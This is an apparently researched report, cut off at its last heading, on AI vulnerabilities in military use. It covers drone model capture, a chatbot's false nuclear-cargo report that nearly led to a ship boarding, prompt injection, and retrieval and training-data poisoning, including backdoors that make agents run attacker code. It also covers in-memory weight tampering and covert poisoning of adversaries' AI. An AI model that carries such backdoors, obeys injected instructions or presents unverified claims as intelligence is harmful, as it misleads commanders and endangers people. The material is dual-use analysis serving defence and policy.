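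In June 2025, Ukrainian air defence units intercepted an upgraded Russian Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, over the Sumy region. Ukrainian military intelligence found that it carried a thermal camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for running AI models. According to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), this equipment allows the drone to identify a target and steer towards it at the end of its flight without GPS.

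Disguises and decoys can mislead a camera, though false navigation signals can't. If a drone navigates by satellite for most of its flight and by camera at the end, the defender can first try to keep it from reaching the right area and, if that fails, try to make the target look like something else. A cheap drone has little room for extra sensors whose data could be combined with the camera's. A thermal camera detects heat instead of colour, so ordinary paint may do little against it, but a heated dummy may work.

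Other countermeasures to jamming don't involve recognition. Recorded Future cites a Ukrainian air force officer who said in April 2026 that Shaheds relay signals for one another to get around jamming. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable have no radio control link to jam.

The evidence on Iran is mostly about transfers. Western media reported that Russia supplied it with modified Shahed components, including navigation and targeting technology. Analysts also identified Russian serial markings in unconfirmed pictures of drone wreckage near Dubai in March 2026. The Economist described a Russian proposal to supply drones that resist jamming, but this does not show that any were delivered. Iran says its Arash-2 drone navigates with AI, but no independent source has confirmed this. Recorded Future found no public examination of a downed Iranian drone between 28 February and 1 June 2026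 that identified AI components.

The best-supported claim about AI target recognition on Iran's side may be about satellite images. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that the Chinese company MizarVision had published images in which AI had helped identify and label military sites of the US and its allies in the Gulf. Recorded Future says only that Iran may have benefited from these images. Disguises and painted decoys could also mislead this kind of software, but commanders may have more time to compare the images with other evidence than there is during a drone's final dive.

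### What a captured drone gives away

A drone that has to recognise targets without a radio link carries its model on board, so an enemy who recovers it intact may get the model too. Even without opening the storage, they may be able to switch the drone on, show pictures to its camera and see what it reacts to. This black-box access lets them make as many attempts as they like without coming under fire. If they can read the model file, they have white-box access and can compute a disguise directly. If the drone uses a commercial chip, they can buy more of the same chip and run many tests at once.

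The Shahed from Sumy shows that useful hardware survives some interceptions. Recorded Future describes the components that Ukrainian specialists found, but does not report that they recovered a working model or used it to design a disguise. Designing a disguise this way is technically possible but not publicly documented.

Encryption can protect the model file while the drone is switched off, but the drone needs the key to decrypt the model before it can recognise anything. The hackers who took the Flock camera found a key in an unencrypted part of its storage. A tamper-resistant chip that releases the key only to approved software makes the key harder to steal. The crew can also load the key before launch into memory that is erased when the power fails. A drone that has lost power then holds only the encrypted file, but a drone that restarts in mid-flight can't recognise its target. Encryption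 also doesn't stop the enemy from showing pictures to a captured drone that still works.

A drone can also erase its model when it crashes, loses contact or detects that someone has opened it. An overly sensitive trigger will disable working drones, and if losing contact is enough to set it off, the enemy can erase the model with a jammer. A drone that loses power immediately may not erase anything.

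Suppose 1 drone flight in 200 ends with the enemy recovering a readable model. After 500 flights, the chance that the enemy has at least one is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 per cent. If the drones manage to erase their models nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 22 per cent, but after 5,000 flights it is again about 92 per cent. An army that uses drones in large numbers should therefore expect to lose a model eventually, and treat erasure as a way to delay the loss.

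The army can then replace the model on its remaining drones. Feldman and colleagues recommended changing or rebuilding models regularly so that an enemy who obtains one system can't rely on it in battle. But a replacement trained in the same way may share the old weaknesses. In RAND's picture experiment, an attack developed on a substitute model with the same data and design left Blue's model with 10 per cent accuracy, compared with 8 per cent for an attack developed on Blue's model itself.

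Training the replacement on different data may help more, but data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues divided their pictures among three models so that two could stay in reserve, which left each model with less to learn from. Against an attacker who knew neither the data nor the design, these models scored only 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the pictures. Zhang's team thought reserve models might be worth that loss only where the deployed model was very likely to be stolen.

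## A chatbot's false intelligence report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a chatbot wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to board the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on 18 September in a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Nobody has reported that an adversary caused the error, but an adversary could try to cause one like it, because anyone with an internet connection can write some of what document-reading software reads. That makes such software easier to reach than a target recogniser, which an adversary can fool only by putting a disguise or decoy in front of its sensors.

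### From the manifest to the boarding party

US Special Operations Command Pacific, which is based in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest (the list of goods on board), and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) from government databases, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

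The military began preparing to intercept the ship, according to four of CNN's sources cited in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

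The retellings differ on who combined the sources. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the analyst giving the chatbot the mixture of secret and public material, while most others describe the chatbot combining the material itself. An analyst who chose the material could have recognised a doubtful source, but if the chatbot found it, its answer may have relied on documents the analyst never opened.

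### What nobody outside the military knows

Many news outlets covered the incident, but their accounts rely on one CNN story and its anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not give a destination either. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged 'nuclear' cargo* nevertheless says the supposed components were going to Iran. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is the judgement of an unnamed source, who may not have known how China would have reacted.

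The chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, but says it is unclear whether the analyst used it. The difference may be small. According to Hindustan Times, a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, an adversary can practise an exploit on the commercial version and hope that it also works on the government one.

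CNN's sources described the error as a hallucination, the usual term for plausible but false output from an AI system, and one said it was not an isolated case. Without the documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear link, misread a genuine record or accurately repeated a false one, because all three would have produced the same report. There is no evidence that anyone planted a false record, but investigators would have to examine the chatbot's sources as well as the chatbot to rule that out.

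### Which checks failed

No public account sets out the procedures that the analyst and the commanders were supposed to follow. The order of events still indicates where a check could have stopped the error:

| Step | Possible safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest and the original intelligence | The wrong identification went into the report |
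| AI formats the report | The report shows which findings came from a chatbot | The report looked like any other |
| The report circulates | A second person checks the sources before release | The error reached units across the military |
| Forces prepare | Commanders require independent confirmation before they send anyone | Aircraft took off |
| Boarding is close | Officials examine the underlying intelligence | They found the error and stopped the operation |

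US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI output before an operation. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's general principles require military AI to be traceable and personnel to exercise appropriate judgement. But requiring traceability does not settle who has to trace a claim to its source, or whether they have to do so before the aircraft take off.

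Officials found the error by checking the intelligence behind the report. Rereading the report would probably not have helped, since nothing in its form suggested a mistake. The public accounts do not explain what prompted the officials to check. They may have been lucky that one officer happened to be suspicious. If they check the underlying intelligence before every boarding, however, they should catch similar errors in future.

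They also had more time than a school has during a shooting. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 90 nautical miles in six hours, so a six-hour delay will rarely let it escape unless it is close to port.

### How a standard format hid the chatbot

Military decision-makers are used to treating a standard intelligence report as reliable. They had some reason to, because an analyst used to have to read the sources and work out what they meant before writing one, so the format was indirect evidence of that analysis. A language model can produce the same format without the analysis, and readers who judge a report by its appearance cannot tell the difference.

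Suppose that 95 per cent of conventional reports are accurate, but only 60 per cent of reports that analysts take from a chatbot without checking. If the unchecked reports make up a tenth of the total, 91.5 per cent of all reports are still accurate, and readers may not notice the drop. Yet the unchecked reports account for nearly half of the inaccurate ones (4 of the 8.5 in every 100 reports). If AI-written reports were labelled, readers would focus their scrutiny on them instead of spreading it evenly over all the reports, as they do when the format is uniform.

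The people who had to act at Kenwood High School also lacked a fact that would have made them hesitate. The principal had overlooked the notice that staff had cancelled the gun alert.

A label would not be enough if readers ignored it. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton, a US business school, which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the output and rely on it even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Trained analysts may be more careful than the average user, but veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts who have grown used to such tools may trust them too readily.

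### False documents where the system searches

A chatbot that searches for information retrieves documents related to the query and adds them to the text from which the model writes its answer. Anyone who can get a document into the search results can therefore influence the answer without entering a military network. Unlike corrupting the training data, this does not change the model, and the false document can take effect as soon as the system finds it.

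Military decision-support systems draw on many sources of this kind. In *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) list social media feeds, material taken directly from the internet and commercial data feeds alongside sensor and intelligence reports. They also expect such systems to take in new data streams quickly during operations, which leaves less time to check where the data come from. *The Data Is the Target*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, cites the ship incident as an example of the risk of mixing sources, and warns that adversaries can use AI to produce forged documents, synthetic images and large-scale disinformation.

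An obscure cargo ship is easy to forge evidence about because little public text exists on it, so one invented company page or cargo record could make up much of what a search returns. Several copies can do more damage because they look like independent confirmation. Suppose that 1 ship in 1,000 like this one carries nuclear components, and that a certain kind of record is 20 times as likely to appear if a ship does carry them. One such record raises the probability from 0.1 to about 2 per cent, and three independent records raise it to about 89 per cent. A system that counts three copies of the same forgery as independent records will also arrive at 89 per cent, when the probability should be no higher than 2 per cent.

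The best available evidence that chatbots repeat public falsehoods comes from tests of consumer products. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on false claims then circulating online. Of 330 responses, 94 contained false information, 38 were non-answers and 198 refuted the claim. The chatbots most often repeated the false claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran to support the government during its war with Israel.

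That story resembles the one about the ship. NewsGuard's *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War* quotes the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as saying that flights bound for Luxembourg "were never observed entering European airspace". DeepSeek treated this as grounds for suspecting that they had gone to Iran. Meta's chatbot cited data from flight-tracking websites. Both chatbots explained a gap or an oddity in public tracking data as a secret delivery.

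*Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) tested the French company Mistral's chatbot on false claims about the Iran war from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-aligned outlets. The chatbot repeated the claims 50 per cent of the time in English and 56.6 per cent in French. The French armed forces ministry uses Mistral, but told NewsGuard that its tool is customised and completely different.

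NewsGuard deliberately asks about falsehoods that are already spreading, so these figures are not general error rates. A forged record about a single ship would also have far less coverage than a widely shared rumour, and an analyst with secret sources may be able to contradict it. The tests do show that a chatbot can confidently repeat a false claim from public websites even when nobody has tampered with the chatbot.

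Excluding public sources would stop an adversary from deceiving the system this way, but it would also lose useful intelligence. Fortune (2024) describes a contractor that used AI to analyse unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking for US intelligence, with far better results than human analysts achieved alone. A less restrictive rule would let the system search public material for leads but require that, before anyone acts on them, they be confirmed by a source the adversary could not have written.

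Such a rule works better against false alarms than against misses. A smuggler with real nuclear components could plant records of farm machinery to make the system conclude that his cargo is harmless. Officials re-examined the intelligence on the Chinese ship shortly before the planned boarding. But a report that a ship is carrying tractors would not prompt an operation, so nobody would have an obvious reason to re-examine it.

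### Instructions hidden in what the system reads

In prompt injection, the adversary plants instructions for the model rather than false evidence. The planted text might tell the model to reach a certain conclusion about a ship, or to ignore a document that contradicts that conclusion. The text does not have to be believable to a human. An analyst who saw it would probably recognise it, but the system is meant to read material that the analyst has no time for, and the finished report may contain no trace of it.

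*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a public competition in which people made commercial models break their rules, with more than 60,000 successful attacks. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts. Competitors could see whether an attack had worked and try again, but an adversary who plants text for a military system usually gets no such feedback. He has to rehearse on a similar product and hope that the real system retrieves his text.

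An adversary can make up for a low success rate by planting many texts. If each text has a 1 per cent chance of changing an answer, and the chances are independent, 200 of them have an 87 per cent chance of changing at least one (1 − 0.99^200). Assuming independence overstates his chances, because a filter that blocks one text will probably block others like it. He also cannot choose which answer changes. This matters if he wants to provoke a confrontation over a particular ship, but much less if he only wants analysts to stop trusting the system.

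Restricting an agent's powers would have achieved little here, although it does limit the damage when an agent sorts security alerts. As far as anyone has reported, the analyst's chatbot could only produce text, and people sent the aircraft in response to that text.

### Whether a human decision-maker is enough

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The ship incident partly supports his claim, because humans made the final decision and it was the right one. Humans also make grave mistakes without chatbots. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and that a US aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. In 2026, a US missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame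 for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people for the strike.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reply that the system has already shaped the decision before it reaches the human, by selecting the facts, the options and their order. They expect operators to trust the system too much, particularly when it condenses several steps of analysis into one recommendation. Operators are also more likely to accept an answer that fits what they already believe. During a war over Iran's nuclear programme, a report of nuclear components on a ship in the region fitted expectations well.

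Whether human review is a sufficient safeguard depends on what the reviewer can consult. If five officers approve an operation after reading the same false report, their agreement adds almost no assurance, because they all depend on the chatbot's answer. An officer who can check the report against the manifest and the intercepted messages can find the error. He may still fail if the adversary has forged the manifest too, so the confirmation has to come from a source the adversary could not have tampered with.

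That kind of checking takes time, and saving time is the main reason for buying the software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, let 20 people in a US Army corps do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They argue that such systems can speed up other military planning while preserving human judgement. But if the number of targets stays the same, each person is responsible for 100 times as many. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that targeting had declined as a career and he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

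The IAPS memo makes four recommendations:

- **Accountability:** name one person who is responsible for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and keep logs and readable records of the system's reasoning.
- **Research and testing:** fund tools that find and repair manipulation, and test systems in realistic simulated operations.
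- **Purchasing standards:** buy systems that resist manipulation, and require readable records that faithfully reflect how the system reached its output.
- **Training:** teach operators, commanders and technical staff how these systems fail.

Reviewing every target could use up much of the time that AI saves. If 100 targets a day each went through three half-hour reviews, the work would take 150 hours a day, or about 19 people on eight-hour shifts, which is nearly all of a 20-person team. Commanders could reserve the full review for targets where a mistake would be hardest to undo, but an adversary might then aim for the cases that get a lighter check.

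The accountability rules might also not have covered the Chinese ship case. They apply when AI generates targets or recommends lethal force, but the analyst's report was an intelligence assessment that led others to plan a boarding. The planners apparently did not know that a chatbot had written it, so they would have had no reason to apply a rule about AI. To cover such cases, the rules would have to require analysts to record their use of AI from the first query, and require every later document that uses the finding to include that record.

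A readable record could have led the officials who reopened the file to the passage behind the nuclear claim. It offers less protection against a forged source, because an accurate record would still cite the forgery. The realistic tests proposed in the memo could measure how serious that gap is. During an exercise, testers could place false cargo records among the material that a system searches, then count how many of the resulting reports the staff trace to their sources before the order to board.

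## Poisoned training data and tampered models

A forged cargo record can mislead a chatbot only if the chatbot finds it while answering. An adversary can also change the model itself, by planting material in its training data or by altering its parameters after training. The change then affects people who never come across the planted material. Poisoning a large language model's training data used to look impractical because researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, and even a tiny share would be an enormous amount of text.

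### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

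The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and behave normally otherwise. The poisoned documents therefore paired the trigger with random text. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure in a model that has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

The measure was perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is to a model:

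perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random text has a much higher perplexity because nothing in it makes the next token likely. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

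A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens:

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

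If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned documents. The attacker probably also benefits because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poisoned documents.

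The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, although ExecutiveGov, a news site about US federal agencies, reported that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size". Producing gibberish is also much simpler than producing a convincing false report, and earlier research had found complex behaviour harder to plant. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training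 on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to commit to his documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. In Anthropic's view, the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any documents into the training data, rather than the number needed. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

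### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining uses huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training uses a smaller, selected set of examples, ratings and tasks to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A developer might hope that clean post-training removes the effects of any poisoned pretraining data.

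Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors and other effects of poisoned data survive later training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes earlier work in which attackers controlled 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. Three of their four attacks survived post-training, and 0.001 per cent was enough to make a model produce gibberish. By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning.

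In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's program on its user's computer. To instil it, they poisoned 0.1 per cent of a collection of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn the models trained on it into agents. One trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which the victim's own files can supply.

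| Model size (parameters) | Success with the rare string | Success with the file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent misbehaved in at least one of 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never misbehaved. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, against 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned one, so their scores would not have raised suspicion.

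The attack needed far more than 250 documents to work this well. At the document lengths Hu and colleagues used, 0.1 per cent of the training data is about 500,000 documents. When they planted only 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that produced gibberish in every model of the 2025 experiment. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the gap is a strong reason not to apply the figure of 250 to harmful actions. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents, and their results at 4 billion parameters do not directly measure the risk in much larger commercial models.

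### From a web page to the training data

Publishing a page does not put it into a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment on someone else's website would get that far. They inserted comments into stored copies of web pages, so as not to harm real sites, and ran the pages through the kind of software that developers use to prepare training data. The probability is a product of three others:

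P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

The researchers found comments on 3.4 per cent of pages. The software extracted the planted text in 71.9 per cent of cases, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the filters. Together, these rates mean that an attacker would succeed on about 0.13 per cent of pages. The attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They ruled out advertisements as a route because the extracted text does not include their content.

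Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The planted preference was visible after pretraining, but clean post-training removed much of it. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Graf's team planted a general preference and Hu's a response to a trigger, and the teams also used different training and measurements. Neither trend can safely be extended to the largest models.

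### Why military and police buyers inherit the risk

Few armies or police forces can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so they use or adapt commercial ones. Poison can survive this adaptation, like the flaws in public models that Feldman and colleagues warned about, however carefully the buyers check their own data. Hu and colleagues imitated this situation by training on poisoned public text, then on clean data for a particular job. If a police force buys software for writing reports, the risk may already have passed through two companies, one that trained the model and another that built the product on it.

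*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that poisoning differs from an ordinary cyberattack because the attacker does not have to enter a protected system. The system's owners bring in the poisoned material through their normal work. A backdoor can also lie dormant until a crisis supplies the trigger. File paths are a worrying example of a trigger, since the files on an army's own network could activate a backdoor that an outsider cannot reach.

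A model's supplier may be the attacker, or someone may tamper with an open-weight model and republish it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that a supplier can make a backdoor more likely to survive the buyer's later training.

### What tests and signatures can establish

A buyer who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by guessing. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases (50,000³), and trying them all at 10,000 tests a second would take about 400 years. A buyer who can inspect the parameters has better methods, but Hershkovitz describes such audits as expensive and likely to miss small, well-placed changes. Testing on the buyer's own files may work better if the trigger occurs naturally in them, because testers could then set off the backdoor by accident.

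Microsoft and Nvidia advise buyers to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), their guidance recommends cryptographic signatures, which confirm that a file is identical to the one its developer published. The article also describes how ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When triggered, the altered model disclosed a project's login details. A signature check against Alibaba's original would have exposed the change.

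A digital signature does not protect against poison that was already in the model when the developer signed it. In the abstract of a talk planned for November 2026, published by the software security organisation OWASP (2026), the speakers make this point about a Cisco model that security teams use to defend networks. They claim to have inserted a backdoor into a copy of the model, though nobody has independently confirmed this.

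Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it can damage a computer, and the operator can block that command or require a person to approve it. This is probably the most practical defence for agents that act on a network, though not for a chatbot that only writes text, like the one behind the false ship report.

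### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that described the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. ExecutiveGov also cites later research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which found that popular chatbots cite websites linked to the network.

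A citation is good evidence that a chatbot found the page in a search while answering, but it does not show that the developer trained the model on that page. Hershkovitz treats these as separate possibilities, writing that the network's content "may later be scraped into LLM training data or surfaced through retrieval systems".

Researchers can partly separate the routes by switching off the chatbot's search function and asking again. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from retrieval, but if it remains, the model has learned it, though perhaps from another site that repeated the story. Retrieved claims are easier to fix because an operator can remove a website from the search results at once, which protects every later answer. To remove a claim from a model, the developer has to train it further or start again with cleaner data, and anyone who has already adapted the old version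 still has the problem.

Unlike someone who plants comments, the network has the advantage of owning its pages. If crawlers collected the pages and they survived the remaining steps at the rates Graf and colleagues measured, about 4 per cent (0.719 × 0.055), or 400 of every 10,000 articles, would reach the training data. The true figure may be far lower because developers can block known propaganda sites. Even 400 articles would not have the same effect as 250 documents poisoned with an invented trigger. The trigger has no other meaning for the model to learn, whereas a false claim about the war in Ukraine competes with a great deal of accurate reporting.

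### Changing a model while it runs

An attacker with access to the computer running a model can change the model's answers without its training data, by altering the parameters, or weights, in the computer's memory. Under the definitions used so far, this is hacking, not data poisoning. The US security firm Eclypsium demonstrated it in 2026 on a platform made by Nvidia, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News. Its researchers greatly raised the probability a model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

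An intruder usually has to reach one of two components over a network first: a data processing unit, which helps to run a data centre, or a baseboard management controller, a small computer that staff use to manage a server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. The attacker can then read and alter the server's memory directly from the data processing unit. Eclypsium says that this takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing. Lyakhov, a researcher at the firm, has separately described how to bypass the Secure Boot check on one of Nvidia's data processing units, and another researcher disclosed several flaws in management controllers in summer 2026.

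Nvidia replied that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know. It added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts CNN consulted, agreed that the method is the same as in other attacks on memory, and saw no reason to doubt the results. The dispute is therefore mostly about how well operators protect their machines. Eclypsium says the protections depend on how customers configure them. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes different attacks, on two Nvidia graphics cards, that work only if a certain memory protection is off, which is the default setting.

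Cruder damage to a model's memory is easier to notice. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes earlier research in which altered bits reduced a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. An operator would soon take such a model out of service. An intruder who changes only the answers on one subject can mislead people for longer. Zhang and colleagues at RAND assumed that an enemy inside a military network would have more destructive things to do than alter pictures, but misleading a commander may help the enemy more than breaking a server.

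A signature on the model file does not reveal this attack, because the file on disk stays the same. Restarting the model from that file restores the correct parameters, but an intruder who still has access can change them again. The operator could periodically compare the parameters in memory with the original, but an hourly check has only about an 8 per cent chance of detecting a five-minute change made at a random time. For an important question, it may be better to also ask an identical model on a separately managed server and compare the answers.

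### Poisoning as a covert weapon

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, Lieber Institute at West Point, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposed that the United States should secretly poison the data used to train its adversaries' military AI. Enemy drones might then misidentify American vehicles. The government would treat this as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. The poisoning could begin in peacetime, long before the AI is in use.

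Conti thinks poisoning takes few resources from the attacker but many from the defender. Enemy commanders who only suspect it may stop trusting their AI and return to slower human decisions. He expects China and Russia to screen their data, so he thinks an agent inside a laboratory or a contractor would have the best chance of success but also run the greatest risk. He accepts that poisoned data can make errors more likely but cannot guarantee them.

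Conti concedes that adversaries could do the same to the United States, which is particularly exposed because its military uses open, commercial and foreign data. He also concedes that the enemy could blame Washington if a poisoned system killed civilians. To limit the harm, he would apply the principles of the law of armed conflict voluntarily, even in peacetime. Planners would poison only systems with a military purpose and design the triggers to work only in clearly defined military situations.

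Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoned data rarely stays in one military system. Civilian and military developers share and reuse datasets, so the damage can spread to hospitals or aid organisations that nobody meant to attack. The contamination may also be impossible to remove. By contrast, he says, contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel has few consequences for civilians.

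This objection is weaker if the trigger is narrow. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models behaved almost perfectly without the trigger, so a civilian system that copied the data might never misbehave. But the attacker cannot know where the trigger will turn up, especially if it occurs naturally. Using an insider, as Conti prefers, could also confine the poisoning to one military project, but the attacker would lose the low cost and easy access that make public data attractive.

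Even a perfectly contained attack can harm civilians, because a weapon that fails to recognise its target may strike something else. Suppose that poisoning raises the share of an enemy's strikes that hit the wrong object from 5 to 15 per cent, which is 20 more errors in every 200 strikes. The poisoning protects soldiers without harming civilians if those 20 weapons fall in empty fields, but if they hit houses, it moves the danger from soldiers to the people who live there. The attacker has little control over where the weapons land, and Conti himself expects that some adversaries would keep using a degraded system as long as it still destroys things.

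The law is clearest once a war has begun. White writes that a poisoning operation during an armed conflict may count as an attack if the attacker can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage, in which case the duties to spare civilians apply. But states would mostly poison data before a war, when those rules are not yet in force, and the rules do not apply retrospectively if someone later dies as a result. Human rights law only partly fills this gap because its application abroad is limited.

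White looks for a remedy in the Martens Clause, a principle in the law of war that invokes basic humanity in cases no treaty covers. Most lawyers think it too applies only in armed conflict. If it applied earlier, he would ask whether the harm was foreseeable, how essential the affected systems are to civilians, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. He admits this would not yield precise rules or make it easier to prove who poisoned a dataset.

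## One AI model used by both sides in the Iran war

In 2026, people on both sides of the war between the United States and Iran used Claude, a family of language models from Anthropic. US Central Command reportedly used it to help plan strikes on Iran, and an Iran-linked group used it to assemble targeting material on US naval forces. A state that wants to poison its enemy's AI has to get material into the training data and then wait, but if the enemy uses a commercial model, the state can open an account and study the model directly.

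### Claude at Central Command

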